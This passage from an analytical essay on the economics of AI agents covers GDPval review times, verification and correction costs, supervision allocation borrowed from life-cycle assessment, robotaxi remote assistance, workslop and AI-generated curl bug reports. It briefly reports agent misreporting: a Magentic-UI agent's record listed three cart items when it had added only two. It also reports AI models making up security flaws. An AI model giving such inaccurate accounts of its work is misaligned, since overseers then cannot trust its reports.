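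The measurement also leaves out the time an expert spends writing the brief. GDPval tasks come with full instructions and reference files, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length. If an expert needed more than 44 minutes to write the full brief, one try with the model would save no time.

The inputs are uncertain. Experts estimated their own working times, while software timed the reviews. Another summary in the same paper gives the average time for the 220 tasks as 9.49 hours (569 minutes) instead of 404 minutes. With that figure, GPT-5's one-try speed-up would be 1.24x, and the break-even win rate would fall to 20%.

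The 109 minutes also measure something slightly different from checking at work. Graders read the request and the reference files, compared at least two unlabelled deliverables and wrote detailed reasons for their ranking. A manager who checks a single report has less to read and write, but has no expert's version alongside to make the gaps obvious. Patwardhan and colleagues averaged only the time each expert took on their first grading of a task. That average is reasonable for a new piece of work but too long for someone who checks similar claims all day.

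### The same calculation with newer models

Win rates have risen a great deal since 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) lists win rates, including ties, of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 2025 paper defines *w* as the share rated better than the expert's work, but its 39.0% for GPT-5 is almost the same as the 38.8% for wins and ties that the news site Aigazine reports, so the 2025 and 2026 figures are probably comparable.

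The launch material for OpenAI's next two flagship models gives no win rate against experts. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports only an Elo rating, which ranks models against one another, and *GPT-6 Astra* reports no GDPval result.

Newer models also take longer. The news site Briefly quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 worked at more than 11 times the speed of experts, for less than 1% of the cost. The illustration below uses that speed for GPT-5.5, or about 37 minutes a task, and keeps the 2025 figures of 404 minutes for the expert and 109 for the review.

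| | GPT-5, 2025 | GPT-5.5, illustration | A model that never loses, at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 39.0% | 84.9% | 100% |
| Model time only | 90x | 11x | 11x |
| One try | 1.12x | 1.95x | 2.8x |
| Repeated tries | 1.39x | 2.4x | 2.8x |

The technology seems to have become eight times worse when measured on the narrow boundary, but counting people's time gives a saving of 197 minutes a task instead of 44. The cost saving with one try is about 2.5x.

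Review also makes up more of the remaining time, 53% here compared with 30% with GPT-5. Redoing failed work now takes only 61 minutes on average, so even a model that never lost could save at most that much more, while halving the review time would save about 55 minutes. The illustration therefore depends heavily on the 109-minute review time, its oldest input. Experts may need less time to review GPT-5.5's work because it has fewer faults, or more because the remaining faults are harder to find.

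### Timing the checks

A company can time its own staff instead of borrowing a review time from a benchmark. The refund system can record when a clerk opens one of the agent's decisions and when the clerk approves or rejects it. Such logs cover every claim at almost no cost, but they include coffee breaks taken while a claim is open and miss the time a clerk spends asking a colleague about the policy. They also don't separate different kinds of work done in the same window. For example, a hospital's record system can show how long a doctor kept an AI-written note open before signing it, but the log alone doesn't show how much of that time the doctor spent reading the draft and how much adding what it had left out.

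An analyst can measure how long clerks spend checking and fixing the agent's work by watching screen recordings of a random sample of checks and labeling each stretch as checking, fixing or something unrelated. If the time per check varies with a standard deviation of three minutes, 140 recordings give the average to within about half a minute either way. For the refund company, half a minute per check is worth $375 a month. Clerks who know they will be watched probably check more carefully than usual, so recordings may overstate both the time that checks take and the number of errors they catch.

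Surveys are the cheapest method but the least reliable for measuring durations, since the developers in METR's study badly misjudged how AI affected their own working time. Surveys are better for finding work that logs and recordings miss, such as a phone call to the warehouse. A reasonable approach is to log every check, use recordings to correct the logs, and use surveys only to ask staff what other work they do because of the agent.

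The average time per check has to be the mean. Suppose 900 of the month's checks take 3 minutes each and 100 difficult ones take 23. The total is 5,000 minutes, or 5 per check, but the median is 3. Multiplying the median by 1,000 claims would put the cost of checking at $2,250 instead of $3,750. People asked how long a check "usually" takes will probably give a figure close to the median, which is another reason to distrust surveys here.

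Verification can also be hard to separate from correction. A clerk who suspects a mistake may work through the whole claim to be sure, and by then has done most of the correction. Adding a separately measured time for redoing the claim would count some of the work twice. The refund example assumes that a rejected claim takes the clerk 5 minutes to check and another 20 to redo. If the check had already covered 5 of those 20 minutes, correction would cost $637.50 a month less. The safest method is to time each claim from when the clerk opens it to when the company accepts a decision, and to mark the point of rejection, so that the total is right even if the split between checking and correction is rough.

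Under these definitions, the refund company's 83.3 hours of verification ($3,750) and 56.7 hours of correction ($2,550) together cost $6,300, more than 12 times the agent's running cost. Including them reduces the saving from 97% to 55% of the clerks' $15,000. GDPval's one-try formula gives a similar result. With 17% of decisions rejected, people spend 5 + 0.17 × 20 = 8.4 minutes per claim instead of 20, so the company's staff work 2.4 times as fast, even though the agent's fee is one-thirtieth of what a clerk costs.

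### A vendor's figure for rework

Surveys nevertheless supply some of the most quoted figures on this subject. In *Transforming the Friction of AI Into Flow*, Johnson, the chief information officer of Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, writes that for every 10 hours of productivity gained with AI, people spend about four correcting, clarifying and refining its output. Johnson summarises this as nearly 40% of the possible gains lost to rework.

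Johnson's article attributes the figure to "new research" but gives neither the sample nor the wording of the questions, and the wording could change the result. If employees reported the hours they saved before deducting repairs, the net gain is six hours out of ten. If they had already deducted repairs, the net gain is ten hours out of 14, and repairs took up 29% of the gross gain. Both calculations also assume that the hours saved and the hours spent on repairs are accurate, but these seem to be people's own estimates.

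Workday's "rework" is mostly what this reference calls correction, and the refund example shows how much depends on whether it also includes verification. Of the 333 hours that the agent appears to save each month, correction uses up 17%, correction and verification together use up 42%, and the supervisor's 20 hours bring the total to 48%. The Workday figure is therefore a reasonable hint that repairs are common, but a company should not use it in its own calculation in place of a measurement. Workday also has a commercial interest in the subject, since Johnson's remedy is for employers to change how they train, measure and organise their staff.

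### What people miss when they check

Timing a check shows how long verification takes, but not whether the clerk found the errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Like many agents, it gives the user a record of its steps, with summaries and screenshots.

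In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm ran several tasks at once. They had to add a pizza to a shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of 12 aquarium calculations wrong. In the failed pizza order, the agent had added garlic puffs and fries. Its record listed three added items, and the participant believed this, although the browser showed only two.

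Participants found the records long and repetitive, and eight of the 12 wanted to leave the agent running and review its work later. One said it was hard to go back to a task after missing the moment to check it. So a trial in which people check each output straight away may underestimate how long checks take when a clerk returns to them later.

In a further test with 12 people, the researchers tried other ways of presenting the record. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary of the task's requirements. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they often said it was because the agent had followed a reasonable process.

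The third study, also with 12 people, tested a new interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than people using the old interface. These estimates are rough because there were so few participants. A company that measured only the minutes per check would have counted the new interface as a success.

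In the refund example, cutting each check from five minutes to three would save $1,500 a month. Each additional missed error would cost $85, which is the $100 cost of a wrong decision less the $15 of clerk time no longer spent redoing it. The saving would be gone if the faster checks caught 18 fewer errors a month, or 152 of the 200 instead of 170. The company therefore needs to measure time per check and the share of errors caught on the same checks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also saw people change their idea of a correct answer during the task, so the company has to fix its standard before it times the checks.

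### How much checking people choose to do

So far the time per check has been a number to measure. It is also a choice, and clerks may choose differently from what their employer would like. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides how likely to be to hand a task to an AI system (*d*, from 0 to 1) and how much effort to put into checking the result (*s*, also from 0 to 1). The chance that the task succeeds is

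$$p = (1-d)\,p_w + d\,p_a + d\,(1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_a$ are the success rates of the worker and the AI, and $\phi(s)$ is the chance of spotting an AI error with effort $s$. The three terms cover tasks the worker does, tasks the AI gets right, and AI errors the worker spots and fixes by redoing the task. More effort catches more errors, but each extra unit catches fewer than the last. The worker weighs success against the effort of doing, checking and redoing the task.

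For a given level of checking, the worker's benefit is linear in *d*, so the best choice is to hand over either every task or none, depending on the sign of the slope. A small change in circumstances can switch the best choice from one to the other.

The paper's illustrative values show how this happens. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure. A worker too bad at spotting errors for checking to be worth the effort loses 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 units from the lower success rate by handing a task over. If doing the task takes 1.3 units of effort, this worker does everything by hand. If it takes 1.5, the worker hands over everything unchecked, and the success rate drops from 75% to 65%. The employer values success at 26 units and gives the worker's effort only 0.3 of the weight the worker gives it, so the worker gains 0.1 units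 from the switch and the employer loses about 2.15.

A better AI can make this worse. If its success rate rises from 65% to 66%, the first worker loses only 1.26 units by handing over the tasks, less than the 1.3 units of effort saved. The worker therefore stops doing them by hand, and success falls from 75% to 66%. A colleague who is good at spotting errors may gain from the same system. Under the paper's checking function, a worker with an error-spotting ability of 1 and a task that takes 1.5 units of effort does best by handing over everything and checking it fairly thoroughly, which catches about 60% of the AI's errors and raises the success rate to 81%.

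The units are invented, and real clerks don't do these calculations before opening a claim. The basic model also assumes that workers know how reliable the AI is, although Huang and colleagues examine mistaken beliefs separately. The model's practical lesson is that average checking times can mislead. If half the refund clerks check for ten minutes and the other half approve at once, the log shows an average of five minutes, though no clerk checks for that long. The company should look at checking times and missed errors for each clerk. A pilot run by its most careful people may also be a poor guide to what happens when everyone uses the agent.

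Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. They call the widening difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check the measurability gap. They argue that this gap explains why chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first, since a person can check these in seconds. As the gap grows, firms find it worthwhile to use unchecked output, because they keep the savings while others bear part of the risk.

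The GDPval figures fit the first half of this argument, with review taking up a larger share of the total as models improve, but they give less support to the idea that human limits fix the cost of checking. In the third Magentic-UI study, changing a screen cut the time people needed to find errors, although it didn't make them more accurate. Machines can also do some of the checking. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 71%, though Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders. Catalini and colleagues object that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, which would make people more confident without making the work safer. Agreement rates can't settle this, because a grader could match the experts on most comparisons and still miss the same serious errors as the agent.

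They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing it, and agents take over the routine tasks that beginners learn from. At the refund company, clerks now decide by hand only the 170 claims a month that they reject. New clerks would have far less practice than their colleagues had, so over time checks may take longer than five minutes and catch less than 85% of errors. The company would notice only if it repeated the timing with new clerks in the sample.

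## Dividing supervision and set-up costs among tasks

The refund company's table includes $900 a month for supervision and $1,500 for set-up, neither of which belongs to any particular claim. Spread over 1,000 claims, they add $2.40 to the cost of each, nearly five times the agent's running cost of $0.50. The $0.90 for supervision doesn't measure the attention each claim receives, because the supervisor reads a policy change once for all claims, watches several agents on one screen and answers emails while nothing needs a decision. Likewise, the set-up cost covers instructions and tests that serve every claim the agent will ever decide. The per-claim figure therefore depends on how many agents share the supervisor and how many months the set-up lasts, and somebody has to choose both numbers.

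### Before, during and after a run

Suppose the supervisor spends 20 hours a month on the agent. Before the agent runs, the supervisor spends 6 hours revising its instructions and deciding which payments need approval. During the runs, the supervisor spends 6 hours approving payments and answering the agent's questions, and another 6 watching for problems. Afterwards, the supervisor spends 2 hours reading the logs and reporting faults to the IT team. The company times the clerks' checks of each decision separately, as verification.

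Only the approvals and answers take more time as the number of claims grows. If the agent handled 2,000 claims instead of 1,000, supervision would take about 26 hours, and its average cost would fall from $0.90 to $0.59 a claim, with each extra claim adding $0.27. A company would use the $0.27 to decide whether to send the agent more claims, and the whole $900 to decide whether to have an agent at all.

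Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that when people stop watching each step, verification work moves elsewhere. Someone has to set the agent's permissions beforehand, keep enough evidence to intervene during the run, and repair any damage afterwards.

Published descriptions of agents don't help a buyer much in estimating how long that work takes. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly described how the agent uses tools and 37 how its actions are recorded, but only 6 described where a person or rule can stop it, and 2 how to recover from a mistake. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their detail, and companies may have unpublished controls.

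### What OpenAI's agent-workdays measure

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A growing number of researchers were running four or more agents at once.

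An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so it measures an input. If a new model did the same work in half the time, the 3.1 figure would fall to about 1.6, while an agent that kept retrying a task it couldn't complete would raise it. The refund agent takes three minutes a claim and runs for 50 hours a month, while people spend 160 hours supervising, checking and correcting it. That is 0.31 agent-workdays per human workday.

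The 3.1 figure is easy to misread. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, presented it as more than three days of "research output" for each day that people work. OpenAI doesn't claim this, and warns that the overall pace of research probably won't keep up with these measures. Two days later, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), repeated the figure in *The Work Now Within Reach*. She wrote in the same post that customers care about completed tasks, which the figure doesn't count.

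People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning accounts for very little of what the agents write. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Those hours are an estimate of how long a person would take, not how long the agent ran, as Kahn's article has it.

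These figures don't show how much time it took to supervise each task, because OpenAI counts the tasks with an intervention but not the minutes each intervention took. An intervention could be one line of text or an afternoon's work. Agents ran for 24.8 hours per eight-hour human workday, so researchers could have spent at most about 19 minutes supervising each agent-hour, even if they did nothing else. The true figure must be lower because they also did other work, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much lower.

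The ceiling of 3.1 agent-workdays is also an average over people who ran very different amounts of agent work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June the heaviest 1% of users in the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, or 7.5 agent-workdays. Most researchers probably ran far fewer than 3.1 and supervised each one more closely.

### How many vehicles one robotaxi assistant supports

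Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that in February about 70 human remote-assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis, or about 43 vehicles per person. Each week the fleet drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides. Staffing 70 posts around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, so each hour of staff time covered about 340 miles or 34 rides, and each ride took an average of about 1.8 minutes of staff time.

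In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the industry, Waymo declined to give its operator-to-vehicle ratio, calling it confidential, although the letter contains both of the numbers above. Operators do not watch particular cars. When a car sends a question, someone from a shared pool answers, usually within seconds. Most of the time the car settles the question before the answer arrives. The 43 is therefore an average, and nobody is responsible for 43 cars. It also omits the mechanics, cleaners and other staff who make up most of the people supporting the fleet.

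The ratio of vehicles to workers depends heavily on whether it counts everyone employed or only those on duty. If each person works 40 hours a week, Waymo needs about 294 people to keep 70 posts filled, which gives ten vehicles per employee, compared with 43 per person on duty. In *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, Wong cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of six vehicles per remote worker now and 26 by 2035, but does not say which definition it uses. By June Waymo had 3,500 vehicles and more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026), but updating the figure of 43 would require a newer staff count.

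Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reported figures that Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, gave in November 2023. Its cars were under remote assistance for 2 to 4% of their time on the road, and it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At those rates, an assistant would be busy between 30% of the time (15 cars at 2%) and 80% of the time (20 cars at 4%), and waiting for the rest. Charging each car only for its sessions would leave the wages for that waiting time unassigned.

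A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed the purpose of the waiting. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a spike in requests and a backlog that delayed the answers. According to the company's filing with California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026), requests began to far exceed their normal volume at about 5 pm, and it suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Waymo has since added alerts for such surges and a way to tell the cars that an area has lost power, which reduces the number of requests.

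If one person supervises four office agents and each needs help 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once only about 5% of the time. But if the order database fails, all four will stop together. Staffing for the average keeps supervision costs low but leaves the company short of supervisors during such a failure. If it hires enough supervisors to handle the failure, it has to divide the cost of their idle time among ordinary tasks.

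No more recent data on how often robotaxis need help are public. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies, and all seven refused to say, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. May Mobility replied that the companies don't measure it in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. That is a fair point about comparisons between companies, but it doesn't explain why each company can't publish its own trend.

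### ISO's order, applied to one supervisor and four agents

In LCA, dividing a shared burden among products is called allocation, and ISO 14044 ranks the ways to handle it. Assessors should first try to avoid allocation, either by splitting the shared process into parts that each serve one product or by widening the system to include everything the process delivers. If they can't, they should divide the burden according to physical relationships, meaning how the burden changes with the amount of each product. They should use other relationships, such as economic value, only if physical ones don't work.

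Suppose the refund agent's supervisor also oversees three other agents and spends 80 hours a month on the four, which costs $3,600. The refund company got its figure of 20 hours by dividing that time equally among the agents. Time records show that the supervisor spent 14 of the 80 hours on the refund agent alone, 34 on the other three, and 32 watching all four at once.

| Method | Refund agent's hours | Cost a month | Cost a claim |
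|---|---|---|---|
| An equal quarter of everything | 20.0 | $900 | $0.90 |
| Splitting: its own 14 hours, with the watching left out | 14.0 | $630 | $0.63 |
| Widening: the hours saved by removing this agent | 16.0 | $720 | $0.72 |
| Own hours, plus watching divided by number of tasks (10%) | 17.2 | $774 | $0.77 |
| Own hours, plus watching divided by requests for help (30%) | 23.6 | $1,062 | $1.06 |
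| Own hours, plus watching divided by value of the work (40%) | 26.8 | $1,206 | $1.21 |

Splitting the process is the best first step because it needs no assumption about the 14 hours, but it provides no information about the 32 hours.

The company can avoid dividing costs by widening the system, which means comparing all four agents and their supervisor with the staff who would otherwise do all four kinds of work. This gives one net benefit for the group and none for refunds. To get a figure for refunds, the company can ask how many hours it would save by switching off that agent, which here is the agent's own 14 hours plus 2 of the hours spent watching. That is the right figure for deciding whether to keep the refund agent. But the same figures for all four agents would add up to only 56 hours, and every agent could look worth keeping even if the group as a whole lost money.

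Widening the boundary also accounts for useful work, such as email, that the supervisor does while watching. If the supervisor does ten hours of this work, the company can count it as a by-product worth $450, which reduces the cost of watching from $1,440 to $990. The company would need evidence that the supervisor did this work as well and as quickly as usual.

Dividing supervision costs by requests for help comes closest to using a physical relationship, because an agent that asks more often needs more attention. The number of tasks has little to do with attention, since an agent can handle thousands of simple queries without asking anything. Value is the weakest guide to what takes up the supervisor's time, but it does reflect why the company pays for a supervisor. In *System Expansion and Allocation in Life Cycle Assessment*, Ekvall (1999) makes this distinction between physical relationships,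 which model the consequences of a change, and sales value, which models the causes of the burden. Ekvall criticised the ISO order for ignoring this distinction and recommending one ranking for every purpose, and cited earlier writers who thought any choice of method arbitrary.

The choice of how to divide these costs has a fairly small effect on the refund agent's net benefit, which ranges from $4,419 to $4,995 across the table. Adding or removing one minute per check would change it by more than that range. For an agent with a net benefit of $500 a month, the same $576 difference could turn a gain into a loss.

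LCA practitioners disagree about how binding the order is. In an email debate in *Allocation in Recycling* (Gamage, Weidema and Ekvall, 2007), Bo Weidema argued that widening the system is always possible and that the standard therefore requires it. Rolf Frischknecht replied that the standard uses "should", not "shall", for avoiding allocation, which makes it a recommendation. Weidema answered that assessors who may choose freely can get any result they like. For agents, a reasonable convention would be to report directly recorded hours and shared hours separately, and to choose the rule for dividing the shared hours before seeing the result.

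### How long the set-up lasts

Dividing set-up costs over time raises the same problem. The refund company spreads its $36,000 over 24 months, but nothing in the invoices shows that 24 months is the right period.

| Assumed life | Set-up cost a month | Set-up cost a claim | Net benefit a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | $1,500 | $1.50 | $4,725 |
| 12 months | $3,000 | $3.00 | $3,225 |
| 6 months | $6,000 | $6.00 | $225 |
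| 5 months | $7,200 | $7.20 | −$975 |

Spreading the set-up cost over six months raises the set-up charge from $1,500 to $6,000 and reduces the net benefit from $4,725 to $225. The agent breaks even when the cost is spread over about 5.8 months.

Six months is a plausible assumption. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Kahn reports that by early September it had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra, its second flagship model since GPT-5.5. A company doesn't have to adopt each new model, but instructions tuned to one may not suit the next, and the fact that one model passed a test is weak evidence that another will.

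A change of model usually makes only part of the set-up obsolete. Suppose the company spent $20,000 on the written policy and the database connection, which should survive the change, and $16,000 on tuning and testing, which it has to repeat. Spreading the first amount over 24 months and the second over six gives a set-up cost of $3,500 a month and a net benefit of $2,725. The company has to estimate two useful lives instead of one, but each estimate is easier to defend.

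The $36,000 should not affect the decision to upgrade once the company has spent it. The upgrade is worthwhile only if the new model earns back the next $16,000 before it too is replaced, which takes $2,667 a month over six months. If the new model halved wrong decisions from 200 to 100 a month, and the clerks still caught 85% of them, the company would save $1,275 in corrections and $1,500 in missed errors, or $2,775 a month. The upgrade would then barely recover its cost over six months, and would lose money if the model lasted only five.

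Training people is also a set-up cost. At Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, new remote operators train for about a month and then typically work for about six months under the one-on-one supervision of an experienced colleague, according to Wong. Their knowledge remains useful after a model is replaced but is lost when they leave the company. Some of the training also has to change as the cars improve, because operators now spend less time on driving problems and more on passengers.

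### Corrections that the next version uses

Each month the clerks redo 170 rejected claims at a cost of $2,550. The corrected claims show what the agent got wrong and what it should have done, so the company can use them to test or train the next version. The company therefore has to decide whether to charge the whole cost to the current version.

LCA practitioners have debated a similar question about recycling for decades. Suppose a drinks can of newly smelted aluminium becomes scrap, and another manufacturer melts it down for a window frame. The cut-off approach, also called recycled content, assigns all the impact of smelting to the can and only the impact of remelting to the frame. The avoided-burden approach credits the can for the new metal that its scrap will replace, and treats the frame as though it had used new metal.

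The answer depends partly on facts about the market. In the email debate, Weidema argued that buyers already take all the scrap aluminium collected, so a manufacturer who uses more doesn't cause more recycling. Tomas Ekvall suspected that the extra demand would keep scrap prices up and lead to more collection. The 50/50 method, a compromise in Ekvall's thesis, shares the burden between the two products. Frischknecht added that widening the system shows how large the credit is but not who should get it, and that both parties are likely to claim all of it unless they agree.

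Suppose the refund company replaces its agent after six months and turns the 1,020 corrected claims into tests for the new version. This costs $1,000, and writing equally good tests from scratch would have cost $6,000, so the corrections are worth $5,000.

| Rule | Credit to the old version | Charge to the new version for its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | $0 | $1,000 |
| 50/50 | $2,500 | $3,500 |
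| Avoided burden | $5,000 | $6,000 |

Under either rule, the charge minus the credit equals the $1,000 the company spent. The mistake Frischknecht warned about would be to credit the old version with $5,000 and charge the new one only $1,000, which would make the two versions together look $5,000 better than they are.

Spread over the agent's six-month life, the credit would raise the old version's net benefit from $225 a month to $1,058, or to $642 under the 50/50 method.

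Each extreme suits a different decision. A company deciding whether to start with an agent could fairly count the $5,000 if it is confident of building a second version, since the tests would not exist without the first. A company that already has the corrected claims and is deciding whether to build the second version should count only the $1,000. The cut-off rule is the proposed default, because the credit rests on a forecast and the clerks have to redo the claims anyway to give customers the right answer. Work done only for the next version should be charged to that version. If the clerks spent two extra minutes on each correction explaining the agent's mistake for the test set, that would come to 34 hours, or $1,530.

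## Counting costs that fall on other people or arrive later

The refund agent's 60 extra callbacks cost the customer service team $450 a month. If the refund department counted every cost in the earlier table except these calls, it would report a net benefit of $5,175 a month instead of the company's $4,725.

In life-cycle assessment, burden shifting means improving the part of a system that is being measured while moving some of the burden to a part outside it. An electric car has no exhaust, but the power station that charges it and the factory that makes its battery may both emit carbon dioxide. ISO 14040 gives detecting such shifts as a reason to study the whole life cycle. The car may still have lower total emissions, but an assessor has to include the power station and the factory to find out.

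### User, organisation and society

A measurement of an agent's net benefit can use one of three boundaries. The *user boundary* includes the person or team that runs the agent and the time they spend instructing, checking and correcting it. The *organisation boundary* adds colleagues who review, repair or answer for the output, such as the customer service team. The *society boundary* adds everyone else, including customers, suppliers, volunteers who maintain software that the company uses, and strangers whom the agent contacts.

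Someone choosing how to do their own work may need only the user boundary. A company deciding whether to buy an agent needs the organisation boundary, and a public body deciding whether to encourage agents needs the widest boundary.

Some costs cancel out when the accounting boundary widens from the company to society. Suppose the refund agent pays $60 to a customer who has no right to it. The company loses $60 and the customer gains $60, so society loses only the time people spend on the mistake and any encouragement it gives to false claims. But if the agent refuses an honest customer a $60 refund, the company keeps money it owes, and a count of its cash would record that as a saving. One proposed convention is to price a wrongful refusal at no less than the customer's loss, even when the count otherwise covers only the company.

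### Work passed to colleagues

"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't help with the task, so whoever receives it has to work out what is wrong. The coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab coined the term and surveyed US desk workers about it in August and September 2025. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), 40% of the 1,150 respondents had received some in the previous month, and they reported spending nearly two hours on each instance. The researchers used respondents' salaries to estimate the cost at $186 a month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

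BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* describes $186 a month as a cost per employee and puts the total for 10,000 employees at $9 million a year. But $186 a month for all 10,000 would be $22.3 million a year. The $9 million total is consistent with $186 only if the cost falls on the roughly 40% of employees who receive workslop, which makes the average across all employees about $75 a month.

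A larger problem is deciding what to compare the two hours with. BetterUp gives the time as 1 hour and 51 minutes, which it says is about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves. The accountancy magazine AB quotes a similar comparison. If this means that recipients would have spent about 90 minutes on the item anyway, AI added only 18% of the 111 minutes. The cost to each recipient would then be about $34 a month, and the large company would lose $1.6 million a year. If it means that the sender would have needed 90 minutes to do the job properly, the recipient lost 111 minutes but the sender avoided up to 91. The company's loss would be the 20-minute difference plus whatever time the sender spent with the AI. On either reading, the headline figure includes all of the recipient's time without subtracting the work the company would have paid for without AI.

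*Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) makes this objection more generally. BetterUp's survey asked how much of the work people received seemed to be AI-generated and looked complete but was unhelpful, poor or careless. It didn't compare this with the bad work people produce without AI, or ask about good work done with AI. Collins also notes that about 10% of respondents said workslop made the sender seem more capable or creative, which suggests that some of them answered carelessly. BetterUp also sells services meant to fix the problem.

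The survey is still reasonable evidence that some people save time by leaving the checking to colleagues. Axios reports that 18% of those who use AI at work admitted sending content that was unhelpful, careless or poor. To estimate how much extra time this takes recipients, a company could ask them to log the time they spend on a random sample of documents, some written with AI and some without, and compare the two groups.

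### Reviewers and maintainers

Open-source software projects publish their code and most of their discussion, so researchers can see who does the extra work. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied projects owned by Microsoft for a year before and a year after June 2021, when GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a tool that suggests code. They compared projects and contributors that used the five programming languages the preview officially supported with ones that used other languages.

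Projects in the supported languages received more code, and contributions needed 2.4% more revision before the project accepted them. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits (saved changes to the code) and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Core contributors, the quarter who had been most active before the release, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits of their own.

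The extra reviewing probably doesn't explain the whole drop in the code that core developers wrote. If a core developer had been spending 20 hours a week writing code and 10 reviewing it, reviewing 6.5% more would take another 39 minutes, while writing 19% less would free nearly four hours. Either each review took much longer or these developers also cut back for other reasons. Xu and colleagues also could not see who used Copilot, only who worked in a language it supported. The 2021 version of Copilot completed lines of code rather than carrying out tasks.

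*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024) found a similar rise of about 6% in core developers' reviews after Copilot. More core developers took part (up about 4%), and each reviewed slightly more (up about 2%). The agreement between the two estimates makes the increase more believable, though both are small and concern early tools.

The maintainers of curl have faced a much heavier load. curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and online services. From 2019 the project offered rewards for reports of security flaws, and it paid out over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. According to *The pressure* (2026) and earlier posts by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, more than 15% of reports used to describe real flaws, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people submitted flaws that AI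 models had made up. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 but continued to accept reports.

Since then the reports have become much better and the load has grown. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring and that most are now accurate. By late spring the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. In a weekly update of 24 October 2026, Stenberg mentions a spell of about ten a day. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing one report takes anywhere from hours to several days and usually involves several people. If each took four hours of work in total, ten a day would keep five people busy full time. The sender, by contrast, may now need little more than a few prompts to find a flaw and demonstrate it.

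In October the curl maintainers decided to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people could share the work. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. The project has thus shifted part of its burden to its users as added risk.

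These reports also benefit everyone who uses curl, because each confirmed flaw leads to a repair. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. Many came with suggested repairs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, points out that other people with similar tools would probably have found and reported them anyway. If so, the scan should be compared with 45 or more separate reports, and the single email may have reduced the maintainers' work.

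### Work that piles up further along

Companies have the same problem when code arrives faster than the next stage can handle it. CircleCI, which sells systems that automatically build and test each change to a program, analysed 28 million of these runs from thousands of teams. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that runs rose by 59%, while changes to the main branch, the version a team normally releases its software from, fell by 7% for the median team. The share of builds that succeeded was 70.8%, the lowest in five years.

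The two changes may not describe the same teams, because a few very active teams can raise the total while the median team falls behind. The data also have no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of either change AI caused. But the changes are a good reason to distrust test runs as a measure of output. A team that counted test runs would see a gain of more than half, even if its product were improving more slowly than before. Chen and Stratton's study, which found a bottleneck in code review, is stronger evidence of the same pattern because it had a comparison group.

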